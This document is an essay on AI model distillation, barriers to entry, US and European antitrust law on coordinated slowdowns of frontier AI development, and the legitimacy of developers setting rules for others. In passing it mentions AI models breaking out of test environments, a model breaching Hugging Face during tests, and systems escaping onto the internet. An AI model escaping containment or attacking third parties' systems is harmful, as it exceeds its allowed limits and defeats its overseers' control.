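Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a company might ask Claude a million questions and train its own model to give similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

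The developers have cooperated unusually well to stop this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information on how to block it, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI also told lawmakers in February that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. By July, pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic had led officials to threaten sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). These companies have not yet agreed on any common limit on capability, but they readily cooperated to protect something each of them owns, as Ellickson's theory would predict.

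They also have a safety argument. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* warned that copying can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. A copy might be good at writing software but have little training against helping hackers. An article in Just Security added that the copied abilities could reach China's military and intelligence services.

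Preventing distillation could also preserve the lead over China that Amodei believes gives democracies room to slow AI development.

The companies' definitions suggest that they also want to protect their property. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defined adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use of one model’s outputs or reasoning" to train or improve another model. Because this definition depends on permission rather than danger, it would cover a start-up that used Claude's answers without permission to train a harmless maths tutor, but not a company that had permission to copy a dangerous ability. The Forum's brief refers to "malicious actors" throughout, though it acknowledges that each method it describes also has benign uses.

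Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". If he's right, developers are asking the government to punish Chinese companies for something the developers also do to each other, though perhaps on a smaller scale and without thousands of fake accounts.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that distillation itself isn't theft. Someone who distills a model doesn't break in and take the weights or source code, the law doesn't treat an AI system as an author with a copyright, and answers that any customer can see are hardly trade secrets. Using false identities to get around a ban may be a crime, though. He also pointed out that the developers trained their models on other people's writing and have benefited from published research.

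| Measure against distillation | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Sharing evidence of fake accounts and false identities | Developers and the public |
| Hiding a model's detailed reasoning about cyberattacks | The public, and developers too |
| Studying whether copies gain dangerous abilities or lose safeguards | The public |
| Barring a harmless rival from learning from a model's answers | Developers |
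| Giving developers ownership of everything their models write | Developers |

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety, which is a more specific public interest than preventing "free-riding". Developers who share evidence should at least limit it to abuse they can document. Otherwise, like the diamond dealers, they could shut out an honest competitor along with the cheats. A small company that lost access to every leading model at once would have nowhere to appeal.

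### How hard it already is to enter

A safety rule keeps few newcomers out if they already can't afford to compete at the frontier. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI resembles a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Training a leading model is very expensive while answering one more question is cheap, and companies with more users collect more data to improve their models.

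Goldstein and Salib disagreed in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They accepted that only three or four companies compete to build the best model, but argued that others can match it about six months later for a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek said it trained its R1 model for $294,000, though that figure excluded the cost of training the model R1 was built on. Goldstein and Salib also argued that user data matters less now that models learn largely by practising on problems in virtual environments. They thought some market power might help, because companies invest more in new models if they can profit from them for a while.

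This is a good reply to the fear of a permanent monopoly, but it depends partly on distillation. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) described distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and said it made development much faster and cheaper. If the agencies are right, a successful campaign against distillation would leave followers more than six months behind. Sokhansanj was less sure of distillation's importance. Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, compared with 13 million for another Chinese company, MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models were among China's best. However, DeepSeek may have learned more from other American models.

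Market shares have changed quickly so far. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. If the developers had frozen their ranking in 2023, Anthropic would have stayed far behind. But all three companies were already in the market then, and together they had 88% of it by 2025. Open-weight models, though only months behind, had won few business customers and were losing share.

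In March, White House economic official Ryan Baasch was unworried about competition in AI because "at least five frontier AI labs" kept overtaking each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). That competition is a reason not to break up the companies, but customers could lose its benefits if a slowdown stopped the labs from overtaking each other.

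High training costs weaken the complaint about compliance costs. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and $4 million for safety staff is less than 4% of that cost. The complaint is stronger for companies that adapt an existing model cheaply, if a rule treats them like the companies that built the model.

Amodei's supporters can also argue that a slowdown hurts the leaders most, since their investors have paid for rapid growth and followers can use the time to catch up. This is probably true if only the leaders slow down. If everyone does, the leaders also gain some protection from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that outweighs the harm.

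### How to recognise entrenchment

A fall in the number of newcomers doesn't prove that a rule was meant to exclude them. A rule against selling contaminated meat will close some butchers and bring more customers to the hygienic ones. As Kahn noted, San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, even though big chains probably find it easier to comply.

A rule is more likely to be protecting insiders if it excludes people who pose no danger. A safety rule about cyberattacks should cover every model that can help with them, including the leading developers' own, and exempt models that can't. If a small company can show by a cheaper method that its model is safe, that evidence should satisfy the rule. Guilds protected insiders when they turned away skilled weavers and admitted masters' sons on easier terms. AI developers would be doing the same if they exempted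 their own existing models from tests that every newcomer had to pass, or required a board committee at a company that had shown its model to be harmless.

The rule's effects also matter. If accidents fall and new companies still appear, the rule has probably worked as promised. Entrenchment is the better explanation if prices and the leaders' profits rise while accidents continue at the same rate. Regulators can't wait for accident figures on rare catastrophes, so they would have to look at earlier signs, such as whether models still break out of test environments.

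Some barriers are easy to remove without weakening the rule. A government laboratory could test small companies' models for free, and frontier developers could publish their safety tools for anyone to use. If a developer argued for compulsory tests but opposed free ones for its rivals, it would be hard to believe that safety was its main concern.

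## How antitrust law treats an agreement to slow down

An agreement to slow down could be illegal even if it kept no newcomer out. Antitrust law limits what competitors may promise each other, and a promise to develop products more slowly looks a lot like a cartel's promise to produce less. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

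### What counts as an agreement, and which agreements are illegal

Anyone who sues under Section 1 first has to show that the companies agreed on something. Suppose one of the five landlords starts closing at eleven, and the other four see the empty square and do the same. They have made similar decisions without an agreement. If all five settle on eleven o'clock over a drink, they have an agreement, even if nobody writes it down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for doing so.

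Courts then apply one of two tests. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering their purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The landlords' agreement to sell nothing after eleven limits output, so an American court might condemn it without considering whether it helps the families sleep.

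In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applied these tests to AI developers. He thought that most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. He was much more worried about agreements to pause, because developers that promise not to build or release models are limiting output.

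Courts sometimes weigh a limit on output instead of condemning it outright. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did so for a plan that restricted television broadcasts of college football, because teams can't hold games without agreeing on some rules, but it still ruled against the plan. Courts have also cited their own inexperience as a reason for caution, and developers could point out that judges have little experience with AI. The comparison with football helps developers less, since a company can sell an AI model without agreeing with its rivals on how fast to improve it.

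The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and customers can also sue. Customers who win receive three times their losses. If a slowdown made a subscription worth $5 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers for six months, the subscribers would lose $300 million and the developers could owe them $900 million.

### Two Supreme Court cases about private rules

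In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that engineers who won work with low bids would do it badly and endanger the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's answer that this argument was "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally gives people better products as well as lower prices, and an industry couldn't ask judges to decide otherwise.

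This makes safety difficult to use as a defence, even under the rule of reason. Developers can argue that an agreement helps competition, for example because customers can compare models more easily if every developer runs the same tests. But they can't argue that competition in AI is too dangerous, which is roughly what advocates of pacing believe.

Felstead thought a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. The last reason doesn't distinguish AI from engineering very well, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The size of the danger is a better distinction, and so is the scope of the rule. The engineers banned price bidding on every project, however simple, while developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a test. Still, a company's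 lawyers would be relying on an argument that no court has accepted.

The other case limits how developers could punish a company that broke their rules. Members of the Fashion Originators' Guild designed dresses that other manufacturers copied and sold for less. Neither patents nor copyright protected the designs, so the members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings and fined members who sold to a shop on its blacklist. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against this boycott and called the guild an "extra-governmental agency". The Court held that the members could not have acted together to stop the copying even if it had been illegal.

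The guild had the features that make a norm work, including inspection and a serious penalty. Frontier developers would face the same legal problem if they and the big computing suppliers jointly cut off a company for training too fast or for distilling their models. The Court has since softened its position in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), which reserved automatic condemnation mainly for boycotts by firms that have market power or control something their competitors need. That change does little to protect companies that control much of the world's best AI and the computers to run it. Each of them can normally decide on its own not to deal with a rival, but one supplier's refusal matters less if the rival can go to another.

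### Four ways to arrange a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing. Under this scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, and other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. None of them publishes related research in the meantime. They resume only after someone has investigated the danger and the models meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to arrange this, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

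Under voluntary pausing, the developers promise nothing and only public pressure makes them stop. Felstead saw little antitrust risk in this, since a company that decides for itself has not agreed to anything. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 looks like such a decision. But calling a pause voluntary wouldn't protect a company that had privately arranged for its rivals to pause too.

In a pausing agreement, developers contract with each other to hire a third party to run the tests, to tell each other about failures, and to stop until the models are safe enough. Felstead thought the antitrust risk was considerable because competitors would be signing a promise to curtail research and supply. A court could treat the agreement as a plain output limit and never consider the reason for it.

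With a mutual auditor, each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, not with the other developers, and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. If an OpenAI model failed, for example, Google would have to stop work on similar models. Felstead found this easier to defend, especially if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion. However, one company's failure would still reduce another company's output.

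Courts can also find a conspiracy among companies that signed separate contracts. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although each had signed its own contract with Apple. Developers that use the same auditor might also be accused of conspiring if each signed its contract with the auditor only because it knew the others would sign.

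The remaining version is a law that requires developers to pause. A company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with anyone, so Felstead saw no antitrust violation.

| Version | What makes a developer stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own judgement and public pressure | Low |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with the auditor | Uncertain |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High |
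| Pausing requirement | The law | None for obeying it |

OpenAI's charter has included a version of a pause since 2018. It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead noted that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. If the two companies worked out terms, their agreement might be illegal. The clause is so loosely worded that it may never apply.

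### Why a stronger norm is easier to prosecute

A private agreement to pause works best if developers commit to it clearly, check on each other and penalise anyone who cheats. Felstead pointed out that the same features would prove to a court that an agreement existed and show what its terms were. The minutes of a meeting where executives discussed a rival's breach would help a plaintiff as much as they would help developers enforce the agreement.

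Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by keeping their commitments vague. They might all speak in favour of pacing, publish some measurements and avoid saying exactly what they expect of each other. The leading developers behaved roughly this way between September and December 2026. But outsiders can't easily check whether companies keep vague commitments, so the legally safest norm may protect outsiders least.

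Publishing loss curves is a borderline case. OpenAI and Anthropic released theirs to everyone, which is less suspicious than a private exchange. If each company then used the data to set its own limit, it would be hard to show that they had agreed to anything. But if they promised each other to respect Pachocki's "common limits", that would be close to the pausing agreement that Felstead thought so risky.

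Legal doubt may also discourage lawful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Felstead's work, suggested that antitrust concerns may stop companies from going further, and argued that the worst harm is the joint projects that never happen. It is hard to prove that antitrust concerns are the cause, because a company that wanted to keep its unreleased models secret would also have shared only public ones. The fear is still reasonable, since even a company that expects to win may not want to spend years in court.

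### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

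The Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' case. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They say the coordination began with the July letter, which senior employees of several developers had signed. They claim they would be harmed because slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less.

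The subscribers object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also acknowledges the danger of AI, which he said "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through private agreements.

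The subscribers will have difficulty proving an agreement. Hassabis said the details still needed work, and none of the four men named a speed, a date or a penalty. Under *Twombly*, a judge may decide that they had only expressed similar opinions. The July letter is even weaker evidence, because it was a request to the government. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors can lobby together without breaking antitrust law, even for rules that would hurt other companies.

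Some of what the executives wrote could help either side. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thought those conversations had not yet taken place, but the plaintiffs could reply that he knew the plan was legally doubtful. When Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption", he was talking about giving people confidence in OpenAI's safety, and the company can let in evaluators without any rival's help. Still, his statement might sound like a promise to go ahead with a joint slowdown.

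The subscribers' claim of harm also has problems. They sued less than a week after the alleged agreement, before they could show that any product had arrived late. To win damages, they would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement and separate the agreement's effect from delays each company chose on its own. OpenAI, for example, had already delayed its Astra model in August because of the Hugging Face breach.

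As of 19 September, the four companies had not publicly responded, and no judge had ruled on whether the case could go ahead. Even if it fails, it shows the developers that they can be sued over a few friendly posts.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Anthropic and other developers have sought protection from antitrust suits. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity. Like the charge of "moat-digging", his doubt concerned their motives and doesn't settle whether the FTC would sue over a particular agreement.

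In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors in general. They had withdrawn their previous guidelines in December 2024, and the CEI, a think tank, complained that they offered no replacement. The request for comments doesn't commit the department to any view on an AI slowdown.

#### Leaving the law as it is

Developers may not need new protection for most of what they want to do. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research and testing under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a joint venture can also limit damages to the actual loss, so the subscribers in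 the earlier example could recover $300 million instead of $900 million. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggested amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to a specific danger, after a transparent process that others could review.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of a group of unnamed antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write an antitrust exemption. One said that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to keep people safe, and that the government should regulate them in advance. If that is right, an exemption would give more freedom to companies that have too little reason to use it safely.

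#### Guidance from the agencies

Most of the Chamber's experts wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells it how the department would probably respond to a plan. The department sees the terms beforehand and can object to parts that have nothing to do with safety.

In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked the antitrust agencies to say that they won't normally challenge shared safety tests, incident reports or measures against misuse. His proposal would not protect a bare agreement to limit output, so it would help developers test models together but not agree to slow down.

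Guidance also binds only the agency that issues it, and only loosely. Subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, and a new administration could reverse the guidance. One of the Chamber's experts raised a more basic objection, that *Professional Engineers* may prevent the agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety at all. The expert feared that if the agencies could do this for AI, they would soon be asked to do it for other social goals.

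#### A narrow safe harbour

Congress could instead protect certain agreements by law. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill that would let developers work together against AI security risks (Office of Senator Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The sponsors presented it mainly as a response to distillation by foreign adversaries.

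The bill gives developers an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued has to prove it qualifies. The company must have acted in good faith and only to address a security risk that the bill covers, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. Price-fixing and boycotts remain illegal. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the Senate version, adds that companies could coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" after notifying the Justice Department in writing. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop any abuse.

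Latta also proposed a House amendment that explicitly covers companies coordinating delays to reduce security risks (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

Supporters can cite a 2015 law that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust risk. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate collaboration on AI security risks. But an agreement to slow down would make customers wait longer for new products, which sharing warnings about hackers doesn't do. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such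 powerful companies an exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition.

The ban on boycotts limits the danger Hawley described. It also weakens the norm, because developers could agree to wait but couldn't jointly refuse to deal with a company that broke the agreement. They would have to rely on milder penalties, such as public criticism, or on a contract that a court would enforce.

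A waiver from the White House would offer less protection than a law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, the Supreme Court held that encouragement from officials does not excuse an agreement that Congress never authorised. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump is probably safe, since it requires controls and audits and doesn't limit what they can sell. But if the companies used their regular meetings under the accord to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI, Trump's signature would not protect them from lawsuits by their subscribers.

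#### A legal duty to slow down

In June, Felstead wrote that the cleanest solution was for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, though he didn't expect this soon. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

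One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI, an AI centre in the Commerce Department, require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Companies would not have to agree with one another, and the limits would also apply to developers that had refused to join a private agreement. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties such as Hugging Face.

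The main drawback of legislation is delay. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force, and Amodei feared a far more destructive breach within six to twelve months of September. President Trump has also rejected calls for regulation. A badly chosen limit would be harder to correct in a law than in a private code, and if the legal limit proved too loose, developers that wanted to slow down further together would still need an antitrust exemption.

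A legal duty doesn't remove the worry about entrenchment either. Antitrust law allows companies to lobby together, so the leading developers could campaign for a statute that suits them, including one that newcomers can't afford to obey.

### Harm to people who buy nothing

Under the rule of reason, courts ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and they usually judge this by its effect on buyers. If the pubs on a square agreed to close at eleven at night, drinkers could complain, but better sleep for the families living there wouldn't count as a benefit because they aren't buying anything from the pubs.

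Suppose the slowdown that costs subscribers $300 million also lowers the chance of a $200 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $2 billion, and that subscribers would have borne 3% of the damage. They gain $60 million in safety and lose $300 million in service, so the slowdown fails a test that counts only subscribers, even though everyone together gains $1.7 billion. The figures are invented, but the result will often be similar when most of the potential victims aren't customers.

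Outsiders also have trouble using the law when companies agree to be less careful. The Clayton Act of 1914 allows private suits for damages only over injuries to "business or property", so someone who fell ill from smog couldn't have used it to claim damages from the carmakers for the illness. A regulator can still act, as the European Commission did over the AdBlue tanks, but it must show harm to competition, not just to health.

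This narrow view makes sense because judges would find it very hard to estimate how far a six-month delay reduces the risk of catastrophe, and every cartel would have an incentive to claim some public benefit. Abbott went a little further than most. He wrote that companies that coordinate on safeguards may prevent harm that each would otherwise cause to third parties, and that antitrust law shouldn't punish this unless safety is a pretext. But he was writing about tests and safeguards, not a limit on output.

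European law takes slightly more account of outsiders. An agreement that restricts competition can be legal in the European Union if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements also count benefits to society, as long as the buyers largely belong to the group that benefits. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. But the buyers' own benefits must make up for their losses, so the slowdown in the earlier example would fail because buyers would gain $60 million and lose $300 million.

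Britain's competition authority went further in the same year by counting the benefits to all British consumers, but only for agreements to fight climate change. Under a similar rule for AI, it could approve the slowdown if enough of the potential victims lived in Britain. No such rule exists for AI, and an American exemption would not protect developers from European or British regulators.

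## Whether developers have the right to set these rules

Congress could exempt the developers from antitrust law so that nobody could sue them for slowing down together. But an exemption wouldn't make it legitimate for a few companies to decide how fast everyone else gets more capable AI, or how much danger everyone else has to live with. Their rules could lack legitimacy even if they worked.

### Limiting yourself and ruling others

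An AI developer doesn't need anyone's permission to restrict its own models. Its customers may object, but it never owed them the services it withholds, and they can switch to another developer. If all the frontier developers agree to the same restriction and persuade suppliers not to sell to a new developer that rejects it, they are setting a rule for people who never agreed to it.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane gave a definition that separates these cases. An institution rules when it issues rules and tries to secure compliance by penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. It is legitimate if it has the right to do so.

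By this definition, Anthropic doesn't rule anyone outside the company by waiting 14 days. Nor would OpenAI if it slowed down without waiting for Congress, as Altman said it would (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Under Amodei's plan for common limits, developers would go further and make rules for each other. They would also rule outsiders if they penalised companies that refused to join.

An agreement could affect outsiders even without penalties. If every pub in town closes early, nobody can buy a late drink at a pub, although the landlords haven't ordered anyone to stop drinking. Likewise, if the four biggest AI developers slow down together, their customers have no better model to switch to until somebody else catches up. A joint limit by companies that dominate the market therefore needs more justification than the same limit by one of them.

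A defender of the developers could reply that they expose outsiders to harm whatever they do, so a company that needed everyone's consent first could neither continue nor stop. Hugging Face never agreed to the risks of OpenAI's tests, but delay can also harm people. Amodei wrote in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown could leave other families in the same position.

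People have a claim against anyone who endangers them, but they usually have no right to demand that a company invent something for them. So a developer can stop its own work without asking the public, but it owes people a justification for going ahead with something dangerous. This difference shrinks when developers stop others from working. A patient can't complain that Anthropic didn't look for a cure, but could complain if Anthropic and Google together prevented a third company from looking. The third company's research may have been too dangerous to allow, but its competitors are a poor choice to judge that.

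*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) described three ways to pace AI. Input limits reduce the resources, such as computing power, that go into improving it. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they go further, and speed limits cap progress over a given period. A company can adopt any of these for itself. If a group adopts a safety gate for the whole industry, it decides how much risk the public must accept. With a speed limit, it decides how long people wait for the benefits and how long they have to prepare.

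Theories of legitimacy are easier to compare when applied to the same norm. Suppose the four biggest developers agree that none of them will use a new frontier model for AI research until 60 days after training it, the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Evaluators check that they comply. The big suppliers of computing power refuse to serve any company that trains frontier models without joining the agreement, so this is clearly a case of ruling others.

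### Legitimacy from results and from participation

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), his book on the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for a government's legitimacy. Government by the people is legitimate because citizens take part and its decisions reflect what they want, while government for the people is legitimate because it solves problems that citizens share and couldn't solve alone.

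The public has no part in the 60-day norm, so the developers would have to justify it by its results. But Scharpf thought that rulers need more than good results to justify their power, and must also have something that keeps them working for the public, such as elections, independent experts or bargaining between organised interests. The norm would have only its evaluators, who are a weak check if the developers can dismiss them.

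People also have to agree on what a good result is. Nearly everyone wants bridges to stay up, so we can leave most decisions about bridges to engineers. But people disagree about how much danger to accept in return for earlier cures. Reece (2026) quoted the Stratechery newsletter, whose author found the idea of regulating intelligence so off-putting that he would "rather roll the dice and bet on humans figuring it out".

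The mathematician Olle Häggström, by contrast, wants to stop AI development. He had compared it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow down to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) changed that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he assumed for the sake of argument, six such waits would total only 84 days.

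The 60-day norm can't be a success by both men's standards. The developers may know better than either man how likely an accident is, but knowing that isn't enough to decide how much risk is worth taking.

### Conditions for institutions that aren't states

Buchanan and Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They thought it unrealistic to demand that such bodies be fully democratic, but too lenient to ask only whether governments had consented to them. They proposed several conditions:

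- Democratic governments continue to consent to the institution.
- It doesn't persist in serious injustices.
- It provides benefits that people couldn't get from a feasible alternative.
- Its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.
- It gives people outside enough information to judge it and challenge its terms.

No government has consented to the 60-day norm. President Trump signed the September accord, but the accord doesn't limit the pace of development. The norm isn't a serious injustice, and its benefits count in its favor as long as Congress does nothing and the realistic alternative is an unrestricted race. They would count for less once a workable law was available, so a private arrangement like this one can lose legitimacy even if its terms stay the same.

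Developers have loosened their most important promises, so it is doubtful that their conduct under a new norm would match their stated goals. The norm would fail the condition about information if its evaluators had to leave out as much as METR did in its report on Anthropic.

These conditions may be too lenient for companies. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions that governments create to serve the public, whereas a company also has to consider its investors.

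### A say for everyone affected

Many theorists of democracy hold that people should have a say in any decision that affects their interests. Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) how demanding this principle is. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a dam that would take water from people downstream. Whether the decision affects them depends on what the town decides, and that depends on who has a vote. Goodin concluded that the principle makes sense only if it includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on many questions means almost everyone in the world.

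This is plausible for a technology that might kill everybody. A nurse in Nairobi has as much to lose as an engineer in San Francisco, but she has no say in the 60-day norm and no vote for the US Congress. An American law would also fail Goodin's test, since only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, but it would fail by less than an agreement among four companies.

Goodin suggested that if we can't give everyone a vote, we can limit what the decision-makers may do to the people they leave out, or make the decision-makers compensate those people. Compensation could work for a company whose systems an AI model has broken into. Since nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, only limits would help with the worst risks.

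The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Some choices belong to one person, however much they matter to others. This argument is a good defence for a developer that stops its own work. It doesn't cover endangering strangers or cutting off a competitor's computing power, because those choices don't belong to the developer alone.

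### Kindly power that nobody can check

Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. Pettit called this domination, which exists when one party can interfere in another's choices without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions.

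On this view, it isn't enough for AI executives to mean well. The developers who set the wait at 60 days could eliminate it or raise it to 600 days, and the public couldn't stop them.

But people outside the companies are also dominated without the norm, since each developer can take whatever risks the law allows. If four developers bind each other, none of them can act recklessly at will, but they gain a joint power that no competitor can check. We can't tell from Pettit's theory alone which situation is worse. His remedy for both is to use laws, courts and elections to make the powerful answer to the people under them.

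Governments can dominate people too. Leicht warned that frightened politicians might "just shut down a lab or two" if nobody has prepared a better method. Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models, and asked for a process that would avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Companies that could block a competitor's work should have to meet the same standard.

### The case for acting first

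Developers can argue that they have the right to set these rules because they see a danger, only they can act in time, and nobody with authority has acted. Similarly, someone who sees that a bridge has collapsed may park their car across the road without asking the council. The Republican-led Congress declined to pass laws restricting AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Leicht added that passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models.

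The developers also know the most about their models, and their restraint is easier to undo than an accident. They can end a 60-day wait on any day, but may be unable to recall a system that has escaped onto the internet. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since a later cure doesn't help people who have already died, but a short wait keeps more options open than a catastrophe would. Amodei argued that pacing would also give the public more time to deliberate. If so, private restraint could make a democratic decision possible. This argument is stronger than the one from expertise, because developers can know how a model behaves without knowing how long the public should wait for it.

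A driver who blocks a road in an emergency has to move when the police arrive, and can't charge a toll in the meantime. Similarly, developers who justified setting rules as an emergency measure would have to hand the decision over once a competent authority was ready, and give up any commercial advantage they gained from it.

### The case against

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and described the proposals as "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic’s way". In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter introducing the article, Karpf noted that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Even a sincere person is a poor judge of a rule that could make him richer, which is why judges step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own.

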